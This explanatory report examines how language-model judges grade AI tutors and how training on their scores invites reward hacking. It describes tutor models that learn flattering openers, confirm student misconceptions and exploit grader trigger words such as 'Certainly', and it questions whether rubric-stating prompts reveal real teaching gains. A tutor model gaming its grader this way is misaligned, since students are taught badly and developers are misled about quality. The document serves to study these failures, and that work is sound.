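# Tutoring models that satisfy their graders while teaching badly

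## Fluent explanations, poor teaching, and how tutoring models are graded

A tutor model is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to teach a student through dialogue. Many people already learn this way, often from general chatbots. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) cites an estimate that learning and knowledge-seeking make up 30 to 40% of consumer conversations with ChatGPT.

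Experts can grade tutoring models by reading transcripts and rating them. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) describes such ratings as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. Developers therefore give much of the grading to a judge, another language model that reads a reply or a whole dialogue and returns a score or an accept/reject verdict. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that it scores one by one.

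Developers use the scores to train tutor models as well as to rank them. During training, a judge scores the model's practice tutoring, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the real goal of student learning, so a tutor model can raise its score while teaching worse.

### One wrong sum, four replies

Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, and writes 2/5. *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions* (Gabriel, Coché and colleagues, 2013), a study of 439 Belgian pupils in Grades 4 to 6, describes errors of this form as typical. It links them to "whole number bias", the habit of treating a fraction's numerator and denominator as separate whole numbers.

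The correct sum is 5/6. The answer 2/5 must be wrong because it is less than 1/2, which is one of the numbers being added.

Here are four replies a tutor might give. They and their marks are illustrations, not output from a real tutor or judge.

- Reply A: "Which is bigger, 2/5 or the 1/2 you started with? And if you cut a half and a third from the same bar, are the pieces the same size?"
- Reply B: "Wonderful work! First you added the tops, then you added the bottoms, and that gives 2/5. You have a real feel for fractions! What would 1/4 + 1/5 be?"
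- Reply C: "Great effort, you're so close! Step 1: the bottoms must match, so use sixths. Step 2: 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/6. Step 3: simplify to 1/3. Can you see why matching the bottoms matters?"
- Reply D: "Nice try! Halves and thirds are different sizes, so we can't add them yet. Step 1: 1/2 = 3/6 and 1/3 = 2/6. Step 2: 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. Does that make sense?"

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
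| Style: encouraging tone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Style: asks the student a question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Style: sets out steps in order | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Style total (of 3)** | **1** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| Content: everything stated is true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Content: recognises the mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Content: addresses its cause | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Content: gives no answer away | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
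| **Content total (of 4)** | **4** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

The style rubric ranks the best reply last and does not distinguish between the other three. A judge that behaves this way is a surface judge, meaning that its verdict depends mostly on how a reply sounds and is structured, and little on whether the content is right for this student. Reply C is the hardest case for such a judge. It uses the right vocabulary and starts with the right step, but then changes the denominators without changing the numerators. As a result, it gives 1/3 as the sum of 1/2 and 1/3.

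Rubrics in use mix the substance of teaching with how a reply comes across. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) proposes eight dimensions for evaluating a tutor's reply to a student's mistake. Five concern substance: whether the tutor identifies the mistake, locates it, withholds the final answer, gives correct guidance and makes the next step clear. The other three are coherence with what the student said earlier, an encouraging tone, and sounding human. The annotators treated every dimension as independent, and the paper leaves open how much each should count. That is reasonable for describing replies, but it becomes risky if someone trains a model on the sum of the eight scores, because a high score for tone can then offset a failure to identify the mistake.

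*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) observes that assessments of tutoring emphasize engagement, empathy and conciseness, and typically measure them separately from correctness and error identification.

### What counts as a pedagogical error

A pedagogical error is a fault in a tutor's reply that harms learning. False statements are the most obvious kind. Petukhova and colleagues check a reply's facts first, count it as poor by default if it contains an error, and rate the teaching only in replies that pass.

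A tutor can also confirm a mistake without saying anything false. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of whether tutor models teach different groups of students equally well, marks a mistake as unrecognised if the tutor ignores it, accepts it, or builds further reasoning on it. Reply B would still fail if it dropped its praise and went on to 1/4 + 1/5. A vague prompt, such as asking the student to go through the steps again, also fails because it does not target the error. Petukhova and colleagues treat a bare "Nice try" the same way.

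A tutor can also notice a mistake but misdiagnose its cause. "Check your adding" would be a bad reply to 2/5, because the student added the numerators (1 + 1 = 2) and the denominators (2 + 3 = 5) correctly. Checking would turn up no error and give the student more reason to trust the method.

The last kind is badly timed help, usually in the form of answer handover, which means giving the student the solution outright or leaving only a trivial step to do. Every statement in Reply D is true, and it even names the cause of the error, but it does the student's work for them. Maurya and colleagues base their criterion on the principle that students should participate and practise instead of passively receiving information. After Reply D, the student can copy down 5/6 and answer "yes" to "Does that make sense?" without either the student or the tutor finding out whether the student could have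 converted the fractions alone.

How bad this is depends on circumstances, and educators disagree about it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) presents both sides. Explicit guidance is important to instruction, an explanation written for one student's error can address the misconception directly, and studies have found that explanatory feedback from language models is better than no feedback. However, students learn best through a cycle of practice, errors and feedback, in which the errors expose gaps they did not know about. A good hint has to move the student forward without giving away the answer. Reply D might therefore be the best of the four after two failed attempts, or as a worked example just before a new problem. It is probably a poor response to a first mistake if nothing follows it. A judge that sees only the reply cannot distinguish these cases.

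A tutoring model can also stay accurate by making few claims. Petukhova and colleagues manually reviewed replies from SocraticLM, an earlier open tutoring model, and found that it avoided factual errors partly by asking generic follow-up questions instead of engaging with the student's misconception.

### How scores become behaviour

Some judges are general-purpose language models with a prompt and a rubric. Others are reward models, which developers train on comparisons of replies to output a single quality score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard training objective. For each pair of replies, one preferred and one rejected, the model minimises

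loss = −log σ(score of preferred − score of rejected)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above the rejected one. Only the difference matters, so the score has no absolute meaning. Nothing in the objective specifies *why* people preferred one reply, either. If the better replies in the data also tended to be warmer or longer, a reward model can lower its loss partly by scoring warmth or length.

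Developers usually train a tutor model against a judge with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Real students are slow and scarce, so the tutor trains with a simulated student, which is a language model or a formula that stands in for a learner.

Tio and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. Their tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, held conversations with a simulated student. A larger model from the same family graded each complete conversation, giving one point for each of five qualities it found: managing cognitive load, inspiring active learning, deepening metacognition, stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The maximum score was five, and correctness did not count toward it.

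The tutor came to open almost every turn with formulaic praise, some version of "That's great to hear!", and a restatement of what the student had said. In one transcript, the student claims that the Pythagorean theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two sides, and the tutor calls this a great insight. That is Reply B, from a real model. Tio and colleagues call such cases "agreeable inaccuracies" and worry that a tutor producing them will entrench misconceptions.

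The evidence is clearer on the praise than on the inaccuracies. The finding about praise comes from informal reading of transcripts, but the pattern is obvious. GPT-4.1 counted agreeable inaccuracies in the output of six models, and the trained tutor had the lowest rate per thousand words. That ranking doesn't mean much, because two of the comparison models contributed fewer than a thousand words each. Still, the experiment doesn't prove that the reward made false confirmations more common.

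The method they used, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), is widespread and simple enough to work through by hand. The tutor model produces several outputs for the same prompt. The judge scores each one, and every output then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with limits on how far each update can go. If the four fraction replies form one group, their scores have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87 under the style rubric, and a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.30 under the content rubric.

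| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advantage from style | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Content score | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Advantage from content | +1.35 | −0.96 | −0.96 | +0.58 |

With the style rubric, one update makes the good diagnosis less likely and every other reply more likely, including the false explanation. The content rubric fixes most of this, but Reply D, which hands over the answer, gets an advantage of +0.58 under both rubrics. GRPO scores each reply relative to the others in its group rather than against a fixed standard, so a reply with three points out of four is reinforced when two others in the group score very badly.

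The formula has other consequences for tutoring. If the tutor produces only replies like B, C and D, the style judge gives each a 3, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. Training would then do nothing to discourage the false explanations in it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, that such groups are common even when the grader is correct. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates small gaps. For example, scores of 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 give the last reply an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had won by two points. (A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division.) When the judge scores a whole dialogue, standard GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the tutor wrote in it, so if the tutor confirms a mistake in an otherwise charming lesson, a high score reinforces that too.

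### When the score rises and the teaching does not

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, break a judge's score into parts, as groundwork for an experiment with deliberately biased judges:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is how well the output does its job. Bias is the extra credit the judge systematically gives to features such as length, flattery or particular words. Noise is the rest, such as a half-point difference when the same judge scores the same reply twice.

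Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that harms the real goal or does nothing for it. In terms of the decomposition, this happens when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. For example, a tutor's replies might start with an average true quality of 5 and a bias bonus of 1, giving a judge's score of 6. If quality later falls to 4 while the bonus rises to 3, the score rises to 7, and the developer sees a training curve that looks like progress.

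The equation is a simplification. Nobody observes true quality directly in open-ended work, so a rising score is equally compatible with better teaching and with growing bias. Telling them apart takes another measurement, such as a test the student sits afterwards. The terms also overlap in practice. Maurya and colleagues list an encouraging tone among the qualities of a good reply, and a discouraged student may well stop trying. Warmth becomes bias only where the judge rewards it beyond what it does for learning. If bias and true quality rise together, the score is inflated but the condition for reward hacking is not met.

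Bias and noise both make the judge wrong, but training responds to them very differently. A judge that errs at random might accept 20% of bad replies (its false-positive rate) and reject 20% of good ones. Gupta and Joshi show that errors like these multiply the average learning signal by one minus the sum of the two rates, which here leaves 60% of its strength. The signal still points in the right direction. In one study they review, a model reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 76% with clean rewards, but a different model collapsed at 30%.

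When a grader's errors depend on what the reply looks like, the model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in an otherwise perfect checker of decimal sums. In one run, the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and mostly kept reasoning properly, but its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% when it was trained with an error-free checker. In another run, the trigger word was "python". The model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

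The checker's initial error rate did not predict any of this. Training could collapse completely even when the initial false-positive rate was very low, because the rate changes as the model learns. With a checker that accepted near misses, the rate climbed to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. The outcome depended on how much reward a trigger earned and how often the model already produced it by chance. The model did not exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time.

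These results are about arithmetic, so applying them to tutoring is an inference, though a plausible one. Chat models already write warm openers constantly, and if a judge gives a little extra credit for them, a tutor model can use them to raise its score on any topic with any student. A developer who audits that judge on a fixed set of transcripts might find that it rarely accepts a bad lesson, but would learn little about how reliably it will grade a tutor model trained on its scores.

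None of this requires a tutor model to be deceptive. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. In the fraction example, the update uses four scores and the probabilities of four pieces of text, but not the reason Reply B got a 3. A tutor model could learn to praise 2/5 without planning to fool the judge or being able to work out that the sum is wrong.

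## What poor tutoring that sounds good looks like in KMP-Bench and TutorMoments

Two benchmarks from 2026 contain tutoring replies by models, and most of the faults in those replies are not mathematical errors. KMP-Bench compares a model's next reply with a reference reply, and sorts one model's losing replies by type. TutorMoments places a model in a real lesson at a point where teachers thought the tutor had a choice to make.

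### What went wrong in 676 losing replies

*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces KMP-Bench, a benchmark for tutoring in mathematics from kindergarten to Grade 8. Language models wrote its roughly 4,600 tutoring dialogues from outlines that human reviewers had checked. Each test cuts a dialogue off just before one of the tutor's turns, and the tested model writes that turn. The model gets the conversation so far, a description of the student and the lesson's aims, and an instruction to follow one or two of six teaching principles: challenge, explanation, modelling (demonstrating a method), practice, questioning and feedback.

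Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judges this reply against the turn that the benchmark removed. It rates the reply a win, tie or loss on four general criteria, on three more for each principle in the instruction, and overall. It matched human graders on about 90% of the criteria. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, won 84.6% of its comparisons overall. Shi and colleagues sorted the 676 losing replies by hand.

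| Fault | Share of the 676 | Replies (approx.) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed scaffolding (too much or too little help) | 32.5% | 220 | The student wants a harder problem. The tutor sets one, then lists the rules for solving it and gives a range for the answer. |
| Evasion by substitution | 25.8% | 174 | The instruction is to demonstrate an algebraic method. The tutor summarises the student's own method instead. |
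| Evasion by vague questioning | 23.4% | 158 | The instruction is to show how to solve x/6 + 7 = 19. The tutor asks if the student would like to try it together. |
| Inappropriate content | 11.0% | 74 | The tutor uses the combinations formula where a more intuitive argument would do. |
| Factual error | 4.8% | 32 | The tutor concludes that a solvable digit puzzle has no solution. |
| Low-quality interaction | 2.4% | 16 | The tutor asks one broad question where the student needs smaller steps. |

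These are shares of DeepSeek-V3's losing replies, not error rates. The 676 losses are about 15% of the dialogues, so flawed scaffolding appears in about 5% of all the model's replies and factual errors in about 0.7%. The figure for factual errors is probably too low, because people sorted only the losing replies. The table therefore leaves out any false statement in a reply that fooled a surface judge and beat the reference.

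The substitution example comes closest to sounding good without teaching anything. A student had worked out that a political party lost an election by 36,000 votes, and the tutor next needed to show the formal algebra. DeepSeek-V3 instead opened with "Fantastic work!", set out the student's method in three numbered steps, confirmed the answer and offered another problem. The reply was accurate and would score three out of three on the style rubric for the fraction replies, but it taught the student nothing beyond what they had just done themselves.

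Some of the other verdicts are open to argument. In the scaffolding example, Shi and colleagues object to the hint that the answer is a whole number between 0 and 10, but the reference reply offers five answer choices, which narrows the answer further. In the vague-questioning example, the student has just understood where x/6 + 7 = 19 comes from. DeepSeek-V3's reply mentions subtracting 7 from both sides and invites the student to try that step. The reference reply solves for x and leaves the student only 6 × 72 + 7 to calculate. DeepSeek-V3 did not follow its instruction, but a teacher who had not seen the instruction might prefer its reply, and a rubric that penalises revealing answers might score it higher. The two kinds of evasion make up almost half the sample. They count as poor teaching only if the instruction, which a language model wrote, was right for that student.

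In the factual-error example, the student must find the largest digit A for which the number A74, divided by 5, gives a two-digit quotient and a remainder of 4. The answer is 4, because 474 = 5 × 94 + 4. DeepSeek-V3 found 474 and calculated 474 ÷ 5 = 94.8, but it took the decimal as a sign of failure and concluded that no such digit exists, so it deserved to lose. But the reference reply is also flawed. It takes the largest two-digit quotient, 99, multiplies it by 5, adds 4 to get 499, and reads off the first digit. Since 499 does not end in 74, the method is invalid and gets to 4 by luck. Shi and colleagues, who built the benchmark, missed the flaw in this tidy explanation and labelled the reply correct. They also list as an error DeepSeek-V3's true remark that every number of the form A74 leaves a remainder of 4.

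Being good at mathematics does not prevent these faults. Qwen2.5-72B and its mathematics-tuned version scored almost the same on KMP-Bench's follow-up problems (82.2 and 83.2). But as a tutor, the general model beat the reference in 68.5% of comparisons, while the mathematics model did so in 31.0%.

### Replaying a lesson from the moment of choice

In KMP-Bench an instruction determines the right tutoring move, whereas in TutorMoments teachers decide. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues started with 462 transcripts of one-to-one online lessons, almost all in mathematics, with US students in Grades 2 to 7. Twenty-seven experienced teachers reviewed 122 of the transcripts and marked 1,536 moments when the tutor made the problem more accessible or pushed the student to think harder, or should have done so.

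Support, which teachers call scaffolding, includes hints, diagrams and smaller steps. A push might be asking the student to justify a correct answer, setting a harder problem, or stepping back while the student works alone. On average, three or four teachers reviewed each moment and described the situation, what the tutor did and how it turned out. A language model converted the descriptions of the situation into labels, and each moment was given its majority label. There were 738 moments calling for support and 260 calling for a push. The benchmark uses all 260 push moments and a random 260 support moments, 520 in total.

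The labels are teachers' professional judgements, and the teachers often disagreed. When several gave a view, they were unanimous about support 68% of the time and about a push 63% of the time.

To test a model, the TutorMoments benchmark gives it the whole transcript up to a student turn that the teachers chose as the cut point. The model then takes over as tutor and writes three messages. Between them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student, using the full original transcript to imitate the child. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), the announcement from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, includes a replay in which a student can only repeat "four fourths" when the tutor asks what 4/4 means. The replacement tutor brings up a pizza cut into four pieces, the student answers "one whole", and the tutor moves on to 5/5 and then 2/5 + 3/5. The scoring system records this as support, but whether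 it was a good move depends on what the teachers thought the student needed.

The judge is a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. It describes what the tutor did in the replay, breaks the description into single actions and classifies them. It also looks for over-scaffolding, meaning help that takes away more of the thinking than the student needs. Three scores follow, each a share of moments:

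- Support: at the 260 support moments, the tutor supports the student without over-scaffolding.
- Push: at the 260 push moments, the tutor pushes the student without over-scaffolding.
- Restraint: at all 520 moments, the tutor avoids over-scaffolding.

Each model ran under two prompts. The plain prompt tells the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. The other, which Zhang and colleagues call "evaluation-aware", in effect states the rubric. It describes the choice between support and rigour, calls over-scaffolding the most common tutoring failure, and warns against simply accepting a quick correct answer, but it does not tell the model which kind of moment it is in.

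| Tutor | Support: plain | Support: rubric | Push: plain | Push: rubric | Restraint: plain | Restraint: rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 | 0.858 | 0.208 | 0.831 | 0.462 | 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.792 | 0.437 | 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 | 0.896 | 0.223 | 0.712 | 0.546 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.646 | 0.598 | 0.817 |
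| GPT 5.5 | 0.269 | 0.773 | 0.046 | 0.531 | 0.173 | 0.665 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 | 0.712 | 0.088 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.623 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.181 | 0.738 | 0.023 | 0.404 | 0.188 | 0.598 |
| Human tutors (no prompt) | 0.458 | | 0.182 | | 0.496 | |

These results come from the July 2026 working paper, and Ai2 has since run newer models. Under the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 pushed the student appropriately at only 12 of the 260 moments that called for it. The models typically erred by asking guiding questions that led the student towards an answer. Such questions made up 16 to 23% of their actions, against 10% for the human tutors. A transcript full of them looks like good teaching, but the student may have very little left to work out.

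The human tutors' scores do not show the best that people can do, or that models teach better than people. Ai2's project page, *TutorMoments-Preview*, calls the human figures a "naturalistic reference". The teachers had instructions to look for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the dataset is a collection of missed opportunities. The tutors were also trained volunteers and college students on work-study programmes, not career teachers. The five-turn scoring window may lower their scores too, because turns in these lessons average 9.5 words and five short spoken turns can be over before a tutor's strategy shows. A model can fit a hint, an explanation and a question into one message.

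### Did the models need asking, or did they adjust to the scoring?

Every score for every model rose when the prompt stated the rubric. The models may already have been able to tutor this way and needed to be asked, or they may have produced what the prompt described and received credit for it.

Part of the jump comes from the scoring rule that a push earns no credit if the tutor also over-scaffolds. Under the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 avoided over-scaffolding at about 240 of the 520 moments. At least 160 of those were support moments, because it got that many support moments right. That leaves at most about 80 of the 260 push moments where it could have earned credit, and it earned credit at 54. It may therefore have pushed students much more often than its score of 0.208 suggests, but lost the credit by also helping too much.

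With the rubric in the prompt, Opus 4.8 avoided over-scaffolding at about 466 moments. The prompt explicitly tells the model not to over-scaffold, which is an easy instruction to follow. A good explanation for this part of the gain is that the models needed to be told to hold back.

Knowing *when* to hold back is harder, and the three scores don't require it. Zhang and colleagues chose not to penalise a tutor for both pushing and supporting a student in one replay, since a good tutor may push, see that it was too much, and then offer support. A tutor that gives a small hint and asks "how do you know?" every time could therefore do well on both kinds of moment.

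To check for this, they compared the mix of actions each tutor used at support moments with the mix it used at push moments. Their measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they separate:

divergence of P from Q = Σ P(action) × log( P(action) ÷ Q(action) )

The measure gives a different value depending on which mix is used as P, so each tutor has two figures. The human tutors scored 0.179 and 0.177. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.143 and 0.132 under the plain prompt and 0.310 and 0.345 with the rubric, so it distinguished between the two situations much more with the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.173 and 0.182 to 0.181 and 0.181. Its push score quadrupled, but it distinguished between the situations about as much as before, which suggests that it changed its behaviour in both. The other five models rose by less than Sonnet. These figures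 are rough, because they rest on about 50 moments of each kind and the calculation pulls results from small samples towards zero.

The prompt mentions harder tasks, justifications and transfer to new problems as ways to push a student, but at push moments the models mostly asked for a justification. Across all the moments, most models asked for one at 2.8 to 5.1 times the human rate, while the human tutors were much more likely to step back and let the student work. Asking for a justification is a well-supported teaching move, but it is also the easiest push to fit into one message and probably the easiest for a judge to spot.

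The judge is least accurate on this score. On lessons it had not seen during development, it found only 55% of the pushes the teachers had described. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.64 for pushes and 0.93 for support. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5.4 on a different set of tutoring dialogues, with 0.674 for pushes and 0.833 for support. The human annotators there also agreed less about pushes. Judges may detect an explicit "explain your answer" more readily than a tutor quietly letting the student take over the work, which would favour the move the models tend to make, but nobody has shown this. Claude Opus 4.8 is also both the judge and the top-scoring tutor on pushes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may score their own output more highly.

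A smaller experiment shows that such a jump can prove little. In *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (2026), a scaffolding score rose by 0.272 after models received feedback based on the same index that was then used to rescore them. That index matches patterns and keywords, so using the right words may be enough to raise it. TutorMoments has a far better judge, but its prompt and scoring also share a rubric.

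On balance, the models could stop over-helping but had to be asked, and at least Sonnet 4.6 also got better at choosing moves that fit the moment. The size of the gain in pushes is less reliable. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) recommends asking separately whether a prompt changes what a tutor does and whether that change improves learning. TutorMoments addresses only the first question. Its simulated students could not show whether learning improved, because they succeeded unnaturally often in pilot runs.

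### Why "never give the answer" rewards the wrong move

Many benchmarks reward one behaviour at every moment. *MathTutorBench* (2025) scores replies with Ped-RM, a reward model trained to prefer questions and hints over giving the answer away. That preference makes sense when the alternative is Reply D, the true explanation that did all the student's work. But it is wrong when a student needs more or less help than a question or hint gives.

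One of the TutorMoments teachers described a student who began a new problem by saying they didn't need help. The tutor led them through every step with guiding questions anyway. The tutor followed the rule against giving away the answer, but the teacher called this over-scaffolding, because the student had no chance to make sense of the problem alone and the tutor couldn't find out what the student understood.

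The rule against giving answers can also leave a stuck student with too little help. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) notes that withholding help can turn an impasse into productive struggle, but it can also frustrate students and prompt them to look for a way around the tutor. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts three tutors responding to the same request. One answers it, one keeps asking questions and never answers, and one adds support when the learner stalls and withdraws it when the learner makes progress. The second tutor fully satisfies the rule, even when a worked example would help the student more.

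KMP-Bench may show a trace of this in LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model built for tutoring. It won 77.3% of the relevant criteria when instructed to challenge the student and 24.9% when instructed to demonstrate a method. The general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash won 51.1% and 34.2%, respectively. Training that favours questions over demonstrations would produce this pattern, but the scores alone can't establish the cause.

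A fixed rule is practical because a judge can apply it to a single reply, without a panel of teachers who disagree about a third of the time. It also counters models' most common default mistake, helping too much, so a developer whose tutor over-helps everywhere would probably see better teaching at first. But if training continues, a score that always ranks a question above an answer will keep rewarding questions after they stop helping the student.

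## How well language-model judges agree with teachers

Before developers use a judge to rank or train tutor models, they usually compare its verdicts with people's on a sample. Agreement is often around 90%. But most of these samples are mostly acceptable work, so the figures mainly measure how reliably a judge recognises good work. A judge used for training also has to reject bad work, which requires a different test.

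### One set of dialogues, several success rates

In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a tutor's success rate depends on the scoring method. They turned 55 mathematical misconceptions into 106 scenarios. Each has a problem, a wrong answer that shows the misconception, and a second problem that the student sees only after tutoring.

Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters acted as tutors. Their prompts included the misconception, a required strategy such as a counterexample or Socratic questioning, and an instruction not to reveal the answer. GPT-5-mini played a student who held the misconception but could give it up if the tutoring worked. After up to five rounds, the student tried the second problem. Without tutoring, the student solved it only 6.6% of the time, so it was not just answering correctly regardless of the tutoring.

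Lee and colleagues then scored the same 2,250 dialogues in several ways:

| Scoring method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Strict match: the correct answer appears word for word | 42.1% |
| Numeric extraction: the student's number is close enough | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge of understanding | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as judge of understanding | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge of understanding | 81.3% |

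Strict matching and the GPT-5-mini judge differ by 39.2 percentage points, while the best and worst tutors differ by only 6.6 points under that judge.

Strict matching is too harsh, since it fails a student who gives the right answer in different words, but that explains only part of the gap. The judge passed 949 dialogues that strict matching failed, and in 727 of them numeric extraction found no correct number either. Some of those problems may not have a numerical answer. In others, the judge may have passed a wrong answer, because it was instructed to count conceptual understanding as success even when the student makes an arithmetic slip. A teacher who wants to know whether the student can now solve such problems might score these dialogues differently from one who wants to know whether the student understands the idea.

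Lee and colleagues call the GPT-5-mini judge "corrected" without explaining the correction. It may relate to a problem described in an appendix, where a GPT-5.4 judge passed only 26 to 33% of dialogues in one check. They attribute the low rate to mismatched evaluation context. With the right context, GPT-5.4 passed 78.5% of the main set. The two checks used different dialogues, but GPT-5-mini passed roughly 80% of both sets. Giving a judge the wrong context can apparently change the result more than any choice of tutor.

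### Three disagreements in a hundred

Lee and colleagues chose three annotators for their experience with mathematics and AI evaluation, not with teaching. The annotators read 200 of the dialogues without seeing the judges' verdicts. Half of these dialogues were "clean", meaning they had passed automatic filters and GPT-5.4 had rated their quality at 3 or more out of 5. The other half were borderline, with ratings from 2 to 2.99.

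The annotators' majority vote passed 88 of the 100 clean dialogues and the GPT-5-mini judge passed 89. They agreed on 97. Because both passed nearly everything, they would often have agreed by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.89 + 0.12 × 0.11, or about 0.80, which gives a high kappa of 0.85. Pairs of annotators averaged only 0.51, although a majority vote is easier to agree with because it evens out individual annotators' lapses.

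In one of the three disagreements, the student believed that √a × √b = √(ab) holds for negative numbers. It doesn't, because √−4 × √−9 is 2i × 3i = −6, while the rule gives √36 = 6. The student tried two approaches and misapplied the rule in both. The judge credited the attempt to compare methods as evidence of understanding, but comparing methods can't expose an error that both share. The annotators saw that the student still had the misconception.

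Another student had trouble with integration by parts, a technique that splits an integral into two pieces, and tended to choose pieces that made the integral harder. After the tutoring, the student made the same mistake, taking u = cos x and dv = x³ dx, which raises the power of x instead of lowering it. The judge passed the answer because the student had applied the formula correctly, even though the student's difficulty was with choosing the pieces, not with the formula.

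In the remaining error, the judge was too strict rather than too lenient. A student correctly found that sin x / x approaches 1 as x approaches 0, and concluded that a function with the value 2 at x = 0 is discontinuous there. The judge failed the answer because its argument about 0/0 was incomplete, although the student understood the concept the tutoring was meant to teach.

In all three cases, the verdict depended on something other than the target misconception. Both wrongly passed answers also looked like competent mathematics, as one would expect from a judge that grades surface features, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

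Three errors in 100 sounds negligible, but the judge passed 2 of only 12 dialogues that the annotators had failed. The published pass rates and agreement figures are enough to work out the same counts for all four judges across both sets:

| Judge | Agreement on 200 dialogues | Passed, of 37 the annotators failed | Failed, of 163 the annotators passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93.5% | 6 | 7 |
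| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.0% | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.5% | 2 | 5 |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same overall agreement with teachers, but GPT-5-mini passed six of the 37 failures and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed one. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks like the safer judge for training, because its mistakes mostly withhold reward from good work. These rates are rough with so few failures, and GPT-5-mini's false-positive rate of 16% could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 32%.

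These results are good, but they concern the student's final answer, not the tutor's teaching. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues deliberately gave the tutors a wrong diagnosis of the student's misconception. The success rate was 80.8% with the wrong diagnosis and 76.6% with the correct one, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the diagnosis was correct also made no difference when the prompt put it first and told the tutor to address it. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, the simulated student may recover after any reasonable conversation, or the judge may be insensitive to the difference. In any of these cases, a developer could not tell from this success rate that a tutor was working from a wrong diagnosis.

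### What other agreement figures cover

Judges agree closely with experts when the question is narrow or when they have an expert's answer to compare against. *EduFair-Bench* reports an agreement score of 0.94 between its judge and three education researchers on whether a tutor had recognised the student's mistake, across 180 tutor turns. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a judge with an expert's reference answer scored 100 replies by how many of the expert's teaching points they covered. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with an expert's.

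A language model can match tutors' views of a reply's tone better than their views of its usefulness. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), people with experience of tutoring mathematics rated replies on three criteria. The rank correlation between their ratings and a model's was 0.79 for how caring a reply was and 0.54 for how useful it was. The source of a reply can also affect how a model's ratings compare with people's. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that a model rated feedback from language models higher than people did, and feedback from teaching assistants lower.

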